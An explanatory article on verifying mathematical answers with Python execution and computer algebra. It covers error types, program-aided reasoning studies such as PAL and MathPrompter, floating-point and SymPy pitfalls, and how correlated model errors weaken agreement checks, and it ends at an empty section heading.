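# Checking math answers with code execution and symbolic computation

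## What running code can test in a mathematical answer

Large language models are programs trained to continue text, and people use them to answer mathematical questions ranging from school arithmetic to research. A model can write out a solution in words and formulas and do the calculations itself, which researchers call a chain of thought. In program-aided reasoning, the model instead writes a program as its solution, and an interpreter, the software (usually Python) that runs programs, does the calculations. A model and an interpreter can also be used to check an existing answer, whoever wrote it.

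Such checks are attractive because models make arithmetic mistakes that interpreters rarely make. But a program tests only the statement it is given. It can still run without an error when that statement misrepresents the problem or the argument behind it is invalid.

### Where solutions go wrong

Solving a problem takes four kinds of work: reading the question, setting it up as equations or code, computing, and justifying the result. Suppose a question asks for the length of fence around a garden of 7 metres by 5. A solver who writes 2 × (7 + 5) = 26 has made a computation error, a slip in arithmetic or algebra within a correct set-up. A solver who writes 7 × 5 = 35 has calculated correctly but found the area instead of the perimeter. This is a modelling error, a wrong translation of the problem into equations or code, which includes misreading the question. *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning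 Across Languages* (2025) uses the same mix-up to illustrate a failure of comprehension.

Reasoning errors are errors in the justification, such as invalid inferences, unproved assumptions, missing cases and misapplied theorems. For example, someone who goes from x² = 9 to x = 3 has missed the case x = −3. Modelling errors and reasoning errors are together called conceptual errors.

Papers draw the boundaries between error types differently. Yari and Koto (2026), in *AMIR-GRPO*, also sort errors by the stage at which they arise, but they list misreadings separately from bad formalisation and use "conceptual error" only for an unsuitable theorem, definition or strategy. *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025) uses the categories of false premises, false rules, calculator errors and badly formatted answers.

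A hand count by Yoshida, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models*, gives a rough idea of how common each type of error is. They read 583 wrong solutions that Llama-3.3-70B, a 2024 Meta model, produced without tools. The problems came from MATH, a benchmark that runs from secondary school to early university level. They counted 230 errors of logic, 185 of understanding the problem (69 of these from misreading figures, tables and graphs), 135 of arithmetic or algebra, and 32 of mathematical knowledge. Some solutions fall into several classes. The most frequent single fault was applying a theorem that did not fit, which occurred in 77 cases.

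At most 135 of the 583 failures, under a quarter, involved errors that a code interpreter could be expected to remove. This figure comes from one older model, and other models will have a different mix of errors. Yoshida and colleagues cite a report that smaller models are more prone to calculation errors.

In one of their examples, the model had to find the smallest number of eggs that is at least 200 and leaves one over when packed either in twelves or in thirteens. The model answered 157, which is 12 × 13 + 1. The arithmetic and the remainders are right, but the model ignored the 200-egg minimum. The correct answer is 313.

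### Three uses of execution

A problem from AMC23, a set of American school-competition questions, can illustrate all three uses. Among the complex numbers z = x + iy for which |1 + z + z²| = 4, where the bars denote distance from zero in the complex plane, the largest imaginary part y has the form √m/n. The question asks for m + n. Yari and Koto reproduce an attempt by a version of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. It tried x = −1/2, simplified the expression incorrectly, got y = √15/2 and answered 17. The correct value is √19/2, which gives 21.

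The simplest use of execution is to do the calculation, as program-aided language models do with word problems. Here the model would write the substitution x = −1/2 as code and avoid the slip by leaving the algebra to the machine. The imaginary part cancels and the code returns 3/4 − y², so |3/4 − y²| = 4 and y² = 19/4.

Code can also recompute the answer by a second method. For any angle θ, the equation 1 + z + z² = 4(cos θ + i sin θ) is a quadratic in z. A program can solve it for a few thousand angles and record the largest imaginary part among the solutions, about 2.179. The model's answer, √15/2, is about 1.936, so there is an error, though the mismatch alone does not show where.

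Agreement between two ways of solving a problem is stronger evidence when the two differ more. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) discusses a model that sets a problem up wrongly in the same way each time. Drawing more solutions and taking the most common answer may not help, because the solutions share the error. A second program may not help either if it is built on the first one's misreading.

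Execution can also test a claim directly, by substitution or sampling. Substituting x = −1/2 and y = √15/2 into |1 + z + z²| gives 3 instead of the required 4, which shows that the answer is wrong without solving the problem. When a formula is meant to hold for all values, a program can run a numeric spot-check by evaluating both sides at chosen values and comparing them. A clear mismatch at one permitted value refutes the formula. Agreement is weaker evidence. For example, n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it equals 1681, which is 41 × 41.

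Substitution is also an incomplete check in the competition problem, because it doesn't test whether an imaginary part is the largest possible. The real number z = (√13 − 1)/2 also satisfies |1 + z + z²| = 4, and its imaginary part is 0. A program that tests only the equation would therefore accept 0 as well as √19/2.

The same gap appears in a solution that reached the right answer. Yari and Koto print a second attempt, by a model trained with their own method, which also picks x = −1/2 in the hope of simplifying the equation. It does the algebra correctly and gets 21, but never shows that no other x allows a larger y. The proof takes two steps. Since 1 + z + z² = (z + 1/2)² + 3/4, the condition forces |z + 1/2|² to be at most 4 + 3/4 = 19/4, and y cannot exceed |z + 1/2|. The solution would pass any comparison of final answers with or without this proof.

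### What the software returns

An interpreter returns whatever the program computes, such as a number, a list, or True or False. A faulty program may produce an error message or run until someone stops it. None of these outcomes comes with an explanation of what it means for the original question.

Comparing decimals in code can give the wrong result because Python by default uses floating-point arithmetic, which stores numbers in binary with a fixed number of digits. *Floating-Point Arithmetic*, a chapter of Python's official tutorial, explains that one tenth has no finite binary expansion, just as one third has no finite decimal one. The machine therefore stores the nearest fraction available, 3602879701896397/2⁵⁵, which is slightly too large. As a result, 0.1 + 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004, and testing whether the sum equals 0.3 returns False. Exact arithmetic, available in Python's `fractions`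 module, avoids this by storing whole numerators and denominators, so 1/10 + 2/10 is 3/10 and the comparison returns True.

Programs that compare floating-point numbers normally allow a tolerance, the largest difference that still counts as agreement. Correct answers can fail because of rounding if the tolerance is too small, and wrong answers can pass if it is too large. For example, a program that rounds to two decimal places before comparing would accept 22/7 as π, because both round to 3.14.

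A computer algebra system manipulates formulas exactly, so it can keep √2 as √2 without rounding it to 1.414. SymPy is a free one that runs inside Python. *SymPy* (2017), its developers' description, shows how varied its output is. For example, SymPy returns the integral of xˣ unevaluated because it cannot compute it. A query about a property returns True, False or None, where None means "unknown". SymPy returns None when asked whether π + e is irrational, which mathematicians do not know either.

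In SymPy, `==` tests whether two expressions have the same form, not whether they are mathematically equal, so it treats (x + 1)² and x² + 2x + 1 as different. SymPy's tutorial page *Gotchas* recommends subtracting one expression from the other and simplifying, which gives 0 for this pair. If the second expression had a sign error and read x² − 2x + 1, the result would be 4x, the amount by which the two expressions differ.

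The method works for most common expressions but cannot work for all. Daniel Richardson proved in 1968 that no algorithm can decide equality for every expression in a class that includes the sine, exponential and absolute-value functions. SymPy also has a method called `equals`, which evaluates both expressions at random points. According to SymPy's *Development Tips*, comparing an expression with zero using this method returns None when SymPy cannot decide. A program that treats None as False will then reject a correct formula.

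The result also depends on what the user declares about the variables. SymPy treats a variable as complex by default, so it does not simplify √(t²). If the user declares t positive, it returns t. If the original problem allows negative t, that declaration changes the problem, and the software cannot detect this.

A calculation can also lose exactness without warning. Typing `x + 1/2` gives x + 0.5 because Python divides 1 by 2 before passing the result to SymPy. In a more extreme example from *SymPy*, evaluating cos(e⁻¹⁰⁰) to 25 digits and then subtracting 1 prints 0. The true difference is about −6.9 × 10⁻⁸⁸, which the software finds if it evaluates the whole expression at once.

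### False accepts and false rejects

A check can pass a wrong answer or step (a false accept) or fail a correct one (a false reject). A program makes a false accept if it passes the egg answer because 157 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 12 and by 13. Yoshida and colleagues give an example of a false reject. Their script compared a model's final answer with the reference answer character by character, so it would fail −√2 + 1 when the reference was 1 − √2. They used a second language model to recognise equivalent answers and confirmed its findings by hand. For this pair, subtracting one expression from the other and simplifying would have been enough.

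Precision and recall measure how well a check finds errors. Precision is the share of rejected answers that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that the check rejects. The counts below are from an invented example with 1,000 answers.

| | Check accepts | Check rejects | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Answer is right | 672 | 28 | 700 |
| Answer is wrong | 120 | 180 | 300 |
| Total | 792 | 208 | 1,000 |

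There are 120 false accepts and 28 false rejects. Precision is 180/208, or about 87%, and recall is 180/300, or 60%. Someone who means to rely on accepted answers will care more about another ratio, 672/792: about 85% of them are right, against 70% before the check. (Some papers treat right answers as the thing to find. For them precision is this 85%, and recall is 672/700, or 96%, so it pays to look at which convention is in force.)

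Precision also depends on how often the model answers correctly. Suppose a better model gives 950 right answers and 50 wrong ones, and the same check still rejects 4% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. The check then rejects 38 right answers and 30 wrong ones, so its precision drops to 44%.

Recall averages over kinds of error. Suppose 190 of the 300 wrong answers in the table contain computation errors and 110 contain conceptual errors, and the check catches 176 of the first group and 4 of the second. Overall recall is still 60%, but it is 93% for computation errors and under 4% for conceptual errors.

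### When no person looks at the answer

Much of the judging of model output is automated. Benchmarks score thousands of answers, and in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs, software often decides which outputs are good. In Yari and Koto's training, part of the reward depends on whether the final answer matches a known one. If the software accepts a wrong solution, it rewards the model for it.

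An interpreter provides reliable feedback from outside the model. If a model writes that 2 × (7 + 5) is 26, running the expression returns 24, regardless of the model's confidence. Asking a model whether the answer is right may not catch the error. Cai and colleagues report that even large models can stay overconfident and fail to correct wrong reasoning when they lack reliable outside feedback, though they add that the findings concern particular models, prompts and tasks.

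But the model usually writes the program too. It picks the equation, the values to try, the tolerance and the assumptions about the variables, and the interpreter doesn't check whether these choices suit the problem. Cai and colleagues likewise note that running a program takes the arithmetic out of free-form text but doesn't guarantee that the model translated the problem into the right program. Formal proof checkers have a similar limit, since they can check whether a proof meets its specification but not whether an ambiguous question was read as intended.

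The execution of the check is therefore independent of the solver, but the test itself is independent only if someone else supplied it. A model that overlooked the 200 eggs while solving may well overlook them again when it writes the check. Adding the line `n >= 200` would reject 157, but whoever adds it has to reread the question first.

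## Grade-school word problems solved by Python programs

In November 2022 two research groups published almost the same form of program-aided reasoning for school word problems. *PAL*, short for program-aided language models (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022), came out slightly earlier. Most of its experiments used Codex, an OpenAI model specialised in code. Codex is obsolete, but researchers still run PAL on newer models to find out what the interpreter adds.

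### The prompt, the program and the run

PAL uses a model without retraining it. It relies on few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a few solved examples followed by a new question, and the model continues the pattern. In chain-of-thought prompting, each example contains a question, the written working and the final answer. PAL's examples pair a question with a program and omit the answer, because the interpreter will compute it.

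The programs give each quantity a descriptive name. In an example about a girl who has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each, the program stores the 23 as `money_initial`, then subtracts `bagels` times `bagel_cost`. Gao and colleagues also tried adding English explanations between the lines of code, but left them out for mathematics problems because the explanations brought no further benefit.

When the model has finished writing, a script runs the whole program once and takes the result as the answer, without returning it to the model. Gao and colleagues point out that a script could also run the program piece by piece and return each value to the model, but they chose the single run for simplicity. PAL does not compare the result with the question, unlike later methods in which a model checks its own answers with code.

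One of their illustrations concerns a bakery. It bakes 200 loaves, sells 93 in the morning and 39 in the afternoon, and gets 6 unsold loaves back from a grocery store. How many loaves are left? The model's chain of thought added up the sales to get 132 and then wrote 200 − 132 − 6 = 62. The arithmetic is correct, but returned loaves add to the stock, so the answer is 200 − 132 + 6 = 74. A correct program in PAL's format could look like this:

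```python
baked = 200
sold_morning = 93
sold_afternoon = 39
returned = 6
answer = baked - sold_morning - sold_afternoon + returned
```

With a minus sign before `returned`, Python would give 62 without reporting an error. The mistake is in how the problem is set up, so running the expression from the chain of thought would not have exposed it. A program gets 74 because the model set the problem up differently when it wrote the code.

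### Small numbers and large ones

The main test was GSM8K, a standard collection of grade-school problems with 1,319 test questions. Codex solved 19.7% of them when it had to answer immediately, 65.6% with a chain of thought, and 72.0% with PAL. Google's much larger PaLM-540B solved 56.9% with a chain of thought.

The arithmetic in GSM8K is simple. Half of its numbers are whole numbers from 0 to 8, according to earlier research that Gao and colleagues cite. They therefore made a harder version, GSM-Hard, by replacing one number in each question with a random one of up to seven digits. Accuracy dropped to 23.1% with chain of thought and to 61.2% with PAL. Using large numbers in the prompt's examples raised chain-of-thought accuracy by only half a percentage point.

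To find out whether large numbers make a model calculate badly or set up the problem badly, Gao and colleagues compared the written reasoning for the original and altered versions of 25 questions. In 16 cases the reasoning was nearly identical, and they concluded that arithmetic was the main cause of failure. In a question about the price of a bag after a 5% discount, the model correctly took 95% of the altered price, $3,921,772.0722, but got $3,730,654.0682 instead of about $3,725,683.47.

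Some of the printed cases are less clear. The researchers marked a pair about contact lenses as identical, but the working for the original question ignores a 10% discount and the working for the altered one applies it. In another question, a shopper gets $2 off each of three baskets. The model subtracted 3 × 2 dollars in the original version but 18 × 2 in the altered one, where 18 was the price of a basket. With the large number, the model made a modelling error as well as an arithmetic one.

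PAL's results also suggest that arithmetic is only part of the explanation. Python handles seven-digit numbers as reliably as single digits, yet PAL lost 10.8 points on GSM-Hard. That loss must come from the programs the model wrote or from the answers used to grade them.

### How GSM-Hard got its answers

Changing the numbers in a question means working out a new answer, which Gao and colleagues mostly did with PAL. For the 71% of questions that PAL had solved in their original form, they put the new number into PAL's program and ran it again. For the rest, they had the model write more programs, up to 100 per question, until one gave the correct original answer. They worked out the last 50 answers by hand.

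This method assumes that a program is correct if it gives the right answer to the original question, but a faulty program can also do that. Suppose 48 children are travelling in vans that hold 8, and a program computes 48/8 = 6. The answer is right, but the program never rounds up, so with 50 children it returns 6.25 when the correct answer is 7 vans. Gao and colleagues checked 25 programs by hand and found them all correct. With a sample that small, up to about 11% of programs could still be faulty, at the 95% confidence level.

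The alterations also left some questions with no sensible answer, unlike the one with onions at $409,201 a pound, which is absurd but still answerable. One original question describes a bumper-car rink with 12 red cars, two fewer green cars than red, three times as many blue cars as green, and 75 cars in total, and asks for the number of yellow cars. The altered version has 9,318,738 red cars but still only 75 in total. Following the original steps gives −46,593,607 yellow cars. (The model's chain of thought also made an arithmetic slip and answered −55,828,829.) A program will return a negative number of cars unless someone has written a check to prevent it. If the answer key came from rerunning the program, a solver who replied that no such rink can exist would be marked wrong.

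These defects probably don't explain the 38-point gap between PAL and chain-of-thought prompting. In four of the five altered examples that Gao and colleagues print, the written arithmetic is wrong. But PAL itself produced most of the answer key, so GSM-Hard measures calculation much better than understanding of the question.

### What the interpreter adds

In PAL, the model writes code instead of prose, and a Python interpreter does the calculation. Gao and colleagues tried to separate the effects of these two changes by having the model write the program and then state its result without running it. The score on GSM8K fell to 23.2%, close to the 19.7% for answering immediately. They took this as evidence that the benefit comes from combining the model with an interpreter. The test was harsh, though, because the model had to give the final answer straight after the code, while in a chain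 of thought it can write down each intermediate value.

The way the model writes the program also affects the score. When Gao and colleagues replaced the descriptive variable names in the examples with single letters, the score fell from 71.8% to 59.0%. Adding comments that explained the letters raised it to 69.0%. Python attaches no meaning to variable names and ignores comments, so the score fell because the model wrote worse programs when the examples did not tie each quantity to the story. Asking for a one-line expression instead of several steps reduced the score to 47.8%.

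The second group, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022), found much the same in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*. Their programs solved 71.6% of GSM8K, against 60.2% with meaningless variable names and 45.8% when the model had to write a single equation. They also compared programs with a simpler method, in which a calculator corrects the equations in a finished chain of thought. This raised Codex's score on GSM8K only from 63.1% to 65.4%. They attribute the small gain to rigid software that misses many of the equations in the text. Writing a program also leads to better problem set-ups, which may explain part of the difference between the two methods.

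Sampling several solutions per question narrows the gap between PAL and chain-of-thought prompting. When Gao and colleagues sampled 40 solutions per question and took the most common answer, PAL reached 80.4% accuracy and chain-of-thought prompting reached 78.0%. The gap probably narrows because arithmetic slips vary from one attempt to the next, so voting removes many of them without an interpreter.

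### What stayed wrong

Chen and colleagues give the clearest account of the errors that remain when a program does the calculation, though for harder questions than grade-school problems. They examined 198 numerical questions that their method got wrong on TAT-QA, a set of questions about tables and text from financial reports. In 47% of the cases, the program assigned a wrong value to a variable but the calculation was otherwise right. In 33%, the values were right but the calculation was wrong for the question. Another 15% had both faults. The researchers judged the remaining 5% to be correct answers that the scoring had rejected.

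All the genuine failures in this count are therefore errors in the program's inputs or logic. Yoshida and colleagues' count for a model without tools did include arithmetic and algebra errors. The two counts used different models and questions, but one would expect this difference when Python does the calculation. Grade-school problems require less searching through tables, so wrong values probably account for a smaller share of their failures.

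A correct program can also return something that isn't yet an answer. In one of Chen and colleagues' multiple-choice problems, a program works out when two trains will meet and returns 2.05, the number of hours after 11 a.m., but the options are clock times. Chen and colleagues gave the number back to the model to convert to 2 hours 3 minutes and choose 1:03 p.m., so the final answer again depended on the model's reading of the question.

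Chen and colleagues also sorted the multiple-choice algebra problems by type. Programs brought the largest gains on equations, symbolic manipulation, counting problems and repeated calculations, and did about as well as chains of thought on plain arithmetic, probability and geometry. Programs help with repeated calculations because errors accumulate when a model does each step itself. If a model gets each addition right 90% of the time, it will get 50 in a row right only about 0.5% of the time, while a Python loop will do all 50 correctly.

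### The same code, run and not run

*Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?* (Tong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of writing code from the effect of running it more carefully, by having models answer in three ways. In the first, the model reasoned in words and could not use code. In the second, it wrote a Python program and worked through it in writing to reach an answer, which the earlier PAL test had not allowed. In the third, Python ran that same program.

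The 1,113 problems came from 40 kinds of algorithmic task, including arithmetic, sorting, finding shortest routes and optimisation. Averaged over six models and three runs, accuracy was 17.21% when the models reasoned in words, 17.37% when they wrote code and traced it themselves, and 48.84% when Python ran the code. The difference between the first two scores could easily be chance. Running the code raised accuracy by 31.6 points over reasoning in words. On the simplest arithmetic tasks, the three scores were 46.2%, 47.3% and 86.2%.

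Because the second and third methods shared their programs, Tong and colleagues could compare them case by case. In 33.08% of cases, Python got the right answer and the model's tracing got it wrong. The reverse happened in 1.61%. That figure may overstate how often a model overcame faulty code, since the model could have ignored the program and answered from the question.

The Python programs still produced the right answer less than half the time. Tong and colleagues sorted the failed executions and found that 70.43% returned a wrong answer. The others had a syntax error (9.34%), crashed while running (11.55%) or exceeded the time limit (8.67%). Checking only whether each program ran to completion would have caught fewer than a third of these failures. The researchers conclude that many of the errors began in the program the model wrote.

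Algorithmic tasks suit code execution better than word problems do. They state exactly what to compute, which makes them harder to misread, and they often need long calculations that are easy to get wrong by hand. Results also vary widely around the average. On six optimisation and route-finding tasks, execution raised accuracy from 17.6% to 69.7%, while on ten other tasks all three methods scored 0.0%.

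The evidence for stronger models is weaker. Tong and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 350 problems and report that both scored higher with Python. GPT-5.4 scored 42.6% in words and 54.0% with Python, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 52.7% and 77.5%. But the percentages have different denominators, apparently because they exclude responses that the software could not parse. For Claude Opus 4.6, the Python score covers only 138 responses, compared with 330 for words. Out of all 350 problems, it got 174 right in words and 107 with Python, while GPT-5.4 got 149 and 175. The GPT-5.4 result supports a modest benefit from execution, but the Claude result could mainly reflect which responses were counted.

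### Calculation without a plan

The number puzzle Countdown helps distinguish difficulty with calculation from difficulty finding an approach. The player must combine three or four numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. Xu and Wang (2026), in *Learning to Use Tools*, trained a language model on the puzzle and checked its wrong answers for calculation errors anywhere in the working and for planning errors, where the final expression does not equal the target. Some answers had both. Calculation errors were frequent with both three and four numbers, but planning errors became much more common with four.

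Xu and Wang then trained versions of the model that could call a calculator while working. On 1,024 new puzzles, first-try success rose from 26.4% to 35.8% for models trained only on worked examples, and from 50.6% to 56.6% for models that had also gone through reinforcement learning. The models in the first comparison also differed in their training examples. To make the examples for the calculator version, Xu and Wang corrected wrong steps in the original ones and, when the model could not finish a puzzle, inserted an answer from an exact solver.

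Reinforcement learning made a bigger difference than the calculator. It raised success from 35.8% to 56.6%, with the calculator available in both cases. It helped most on puzzles the model could already solve on some attempts. When every sampled attempt failed, the training had no correct solution to reward.

In one puzzle, the numbers 99, 11, 46 and 48 must be combined to make 44. The model without a calculator failed in all 16 attempts. In the attempt that Xu and Wang print, it kept returning to 99 − 48 and 99 − 46, then submitted (99 − 48) − 11 + 46, which it had already calculated as 86. The model with a calculator succeeded in 4 of 16 attempts. In one of these, it found (99 − 11)/(48 − 46) before calling the calculator, which returned 44.

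The calculator can confirm this answer's value because the puzzle states its target. The expression (99 − 11)/2 also equals 44, but it fails the puzzle because it uses a number that isn't on the list. A word problem normally gives no target, so in the bakery problem there is no stated value to compare with 62.

### Newer models and altered questions

Newer models make few errors on ordinary grade-school problems, so two studies changed the questions to test whether the models would still answer correctly. Zhou, Bardoliya and colleagues (2026), in *Program-of-Thought Reveals LLM Abstraction Ceilings*, changed the numbers in GSM8K problems but kept the solution method the same. Kutakh (2026), in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, used GSM-Symbolic, a collection of problems in which both names and numbers are changed. The table compares some of their results with the older ones. All the figures come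 from researchers' own runs, not from the companies that make the models.

| Study | Model | Original questions, words (%) | Original questions, program (%) | Altered questions, words (%) | Altered questions, program (%) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gao and colleagues | Codex | 65.6 | 72.0 | 23.1 | 61.2 |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-4 | 92.0 | 97.2 | – | – |
| Zhou and colleagues | Llama 4 Maverick | 99.0 | 97.0 | 81.1 | 83.5 |
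| Zhou and colleagues | GPT-OSS-120B | 97.3 | 94.6 | 72.6 | 80.1 |
| Zhou and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 97.0 | 96.8 | 73.8 | 77.0 |
| Kutakh | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.9 | 97.2 | 96.6 | 95.5 |

The studies altered the questions in different ways, so only figures within the same row are directly comparable. On the original questions, Codex and GPT-4 did better when they wrote programs, but the four newer models did slightly better when they reasoned in words. When a model can already do the arithmetic, asking for a program removes few errors and can add new ones when the model translates the problem into code.

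With altered numbers, programs were again more accurate than words for the three models from Zhou and colleagues in the table, though accuracy still fell by 13 to 20 points. For Qwen-3-8B, a smaller model in the same study, accuracy fell less with programs than in words, by 14 points against almost 25. Programs were still less accurate on both sets of questions, with 70.0% against 93.7% on the originals and 55.9% against 69.0% on the altered ones.

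Zhou and colleagues found that the programs that ran successfully but gave wrong answers mainly had faulty logic or faulty rounding. The rounding errors resemble the van example, where a program works until the numbers stop dividing evenly. Automatically rounding Llama-3.1-8B's answers raised its accuracy on altered questions from 69.2% to 76.0%. Some of the drop in accuracy may also come from wrong reference answers, which affect about 8% of the altered GSM8K questions, though Zhou and colleagues report that removing these questions changed the results only modestly.

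Training Llama-3.1-8B on correct programs reduced the number of problems that it solved in the original form but failed in at least one altered version from 431 to 212. Yet the overall loss of accuracy only fell from 14.4 to 13.7 points, partly because the trained model failed more consistently and sometimes made the same mistake in every version of a problem. Matching programs for several versions of a problem are therefore weak evidence that the method is right.

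Kutakh compared chain of thought, PAL and step-by-step coding on 1,000 pairs of original and altered questions. In step-by-step coding, the model writes code for one step, receives the result and continues. This method scored 96.4% on the originals and 95.0% on the altered versions. The alteration turned a right answer into a wrong one in 18 cases for chain of thought, 31 for PAL and 25 for step-by-step coding.

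These differences could be chance (p = 0.096). The statistical test also assumed independent samples, but all three methods answered the same questions. Many of the 1,000 pairs are versions of the same underlying problem. On one such problem, the code methods failed on 9 of 11 altered versions, while the chain of thought failed on 2. If PAL accounts for all 9 of those failures, this problem could explain about half of its 13 extra broken answers.

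That problem is ambiguous, and Python will calculate the total for either reading. Allan has 40 cannoli and twice as much corn. He buys 60 more cannoli and "40 fewer corns than the number of cannolis". If "the number of cannolis" means the 60 he has just bought, he buys 20 corns and ends up with 200 items. If it means all 100 he now owns, he buys 60 corns and ends up with 240.

Feedback from the interpreter did not prevent misreadings either. In another problem, a man has five pen pals and drops two. The others each send him two five-page letters a week, and he answers each with a letter of the same length, taking six minutes a page. He writes 3 × 2 × 5 = 30 pages a week, which takes three hours. Step-by-step coding answered six hours every time it was given the original version, while PAL and the chain of thought were always right. Kutakh suggests that the model counted the letters he received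 as well as those he sent. In that case, the values returned after each step were correct for the doubled amount of writing, and none would have signalled an error.

All three methods failed on every version of a question about a flower bed. The bed is 111 feet long, the flowers grow 12 inches wide, and the gardener must leave 1.5 feet between plants. She already owns 17 plants and buys the rest at $6 each. The models' answers were around $162, but the reference answer is $342, which comes from placing one plant every 1.5 feet, for a total of 74 plants, 57 of them new. If each plant instead takes up a foot and is followed by a 1.5-foot gap, 44 plants fit, so she buys 27 for $162. Kutakh attributes the failure to the model's understanding of the problem, but also suggests testing such questions on people to see whether the wording is at fault.

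## Comparing an algebraic solution with a program

PAL runs one program and takes the result as the answer. *MathPrompter* (Imani, Du and Shrivastava, 2023) had a language model solve each word problem both as an algebraic expression and as a Python function, and compared the results before accepting either. Its GPT-type model, with 175 billion parameters, is obsolete, but the check works the same way with any model.

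### How MathPrompter compares two solutions

In one of their examples, a restaurant charges $5 for an adult meal and lets children eat free. A group of 15 comes in, including 8 children. How much does the group's meal cost?

The method first replaces the numbers with letters. An adult meal now costs A, and C of the B people are children. A separate list records that A = 5, B = 15 and C = 8. The model then gets two prompts, one for an equation and one for a Python function that returns the answer. The equation should be A × (B − C), and the function could look like this:

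```python
def total_price(A, B, C):
    return A * (B - C)
```

A script gives A, B and C random values and evaluates both the algebraic expression and the program. With A = 3, B = 20 and C = 6, both give 42. If the results match for every set of random values, the script puts the original numbers back and gets 5 × (15 − 8) = 35. If they differ, the model writes a new expression and program. Imani and colleagues repeated the procedure about five times per question and reported the most frequent answer.

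The random values guard against answers that are right by coincidence, like the one from the van program that never rounded up. For polynomials, a mathematical bound limits how often two different formulas agree at random points. But random values may not make sense in the problem. With B = 4 and C = 9, for example, the group has more children than people, and the equation gives a negative price. A function written to return 0 in that case would disagree with the equation, so the check would reject the two solutions even though they agree wherever the problem makes sense.

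On MultiArith, a set of 600 school problems that need more than one arithmetic operation, MathPrompter scored 92.5%, while chain-of-thought prompting without worked examples scored 78.7%. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from checking that the algebraic solution and the program agreed, because MathPrompter also did the arithmetic in Python and took the most common of several results. Taking the most common result can help a lot by itself, as it did for Codex's chains of thought on GSM8K.

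Imani and colleagues acknowledge that the equation and the program can agree on a wrong answer. Suppose the model misreads the problem as having 15 adults plus the 8 children. It writes A × B as the equation and a function that returns A × B. The two match at every random input, and the script outputs $75.

### What agreement is worth

Suppose two solvers each get 80% of problems right and err independently. When a solver is wrong, it gives one of ten wrong answers, all equally likely. Both solvers are right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of problems. Both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, and in a tenth of those cases, 0.4% of all problems, they give the same wrong answer. So they agree on 64.4% of problems, and about 99.4% of the agreed answers (0.64/0.644) are right.

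Now suppose that on 10% of problems both solvers misread the question in the same way and give the same wrong answer. Each solver still gets 80% right overall, so on the remaining 90% of problems it must be right with probability 0.8/0.9 = 8/9. If errors there are independent as before:

- both are right on 0.9 × (8/9)² = 71.1% of all problems
- both give the same wrong answer by chance on 0.9 × (1/9)² × 1/10 = 0.1%
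- both give the same wrong answer through misreading on 10%

The share of agreed answers that are right is now 0.711/(0.711 + 0.001 + 0.100), or about 87.6%.

| | Independent errors | Shared misreading on 10% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both right | 64.0% | 71.1% |
| Same wrong answer | 0.4% | 10.1% |
| Different answers | 35.6% | 18.8% |
| Agreed answers that are right | 99.4% | 87.6% |

The solvers agree on 81% of problems in the second case, compared with 64% in the first, but their agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is correct. A high rate of agreement is therefore not evidence that the check works.

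Adding a third solver with the same misreading doesn't help either. All three are right on 0.9 × (8/9)³ = 63.2% of problems, and they still give the same wrong answer on 10%. If the check accepts only unanimous answers, 86.3% of those are right, a slightly smaller share than with two solvers, because the third solver's independent mistakes cause the check to reject some right answers while it still accepts all the shared errors.

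To apply this calculation to real models, one needs to know how often both solutions are wrong, and how often the answers match when both are wrong. These rates are 4% and 10% in the example with independent errors, and 11% and 91% with the shared misreading.

### How often errors coincide

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models choose the same wrong answer. They used two large collections of multiple-choice results, one covering 71 models and the other 349. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time in the first collection, compared with 33% for random choice among the wrong options. In the second, where most questions have ten options, they matched 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% for random choice.

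Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, but choosing models from different companies did not guarantee different errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between them. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend using another measure of overlap.

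This trend matters for strong models. If two solvers are each right 95% of the time and shared misreadings cause four-fifths of their errors, then by the same calculation about 95.9% of the answers they agree on are right. Agreement therefore adds less than one percentage point to the accuracy of either solver alone.

Other multiple-choice tests show models tending to choose the same wrong answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. If the models had guessed at random, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular wrong answer. The actual share ranged from about 23% to 100%.

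These figures probably overstate the problem for open-ended mathematics, because a multiple-choice question has few wrong options, some of them meant to tempt people, while someone solving a word problem can write down any number. But errors can still coincide when there are no options to choose from. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested Fermi estimation, which asks for rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. Errors had a correlation of 0.906 between two answers from the same model and 0.591 between answers from different models. With a correlation of 0.591, averaging 30 answers reduces the random error about as much as averaging 1.65 independent ones. However, Fermi questions depend heavily on factual knowledge, whereas a school word problem normally supplies the facts needed.

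In *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) drew up to 30 answers per question from each of 13 small open models. On the GSM8K math problems, a single answer was right 34.3% of the time, and at least one of the 30 was right on 54.4% of questions. Taking the most common answer was barely more accurate than taking a single one. As the number of samples grows, the most common answer converges on the one the model is most likely to give, so if that answer is wrong, more samples make a wrong result more certain.

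Most of the models in that study had to give the answer before writing any working, which explains the low scores. Voting probably helped Codex more because its errors included arithmetic slips in written working, which are easy to outvote. MathPrompter avoids most of those slips by using Python. Its remaining errors are mainly in how the model sets up the problem, and an equation and a function from the same model are most likely to share errors of that kind.

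### Using a different model

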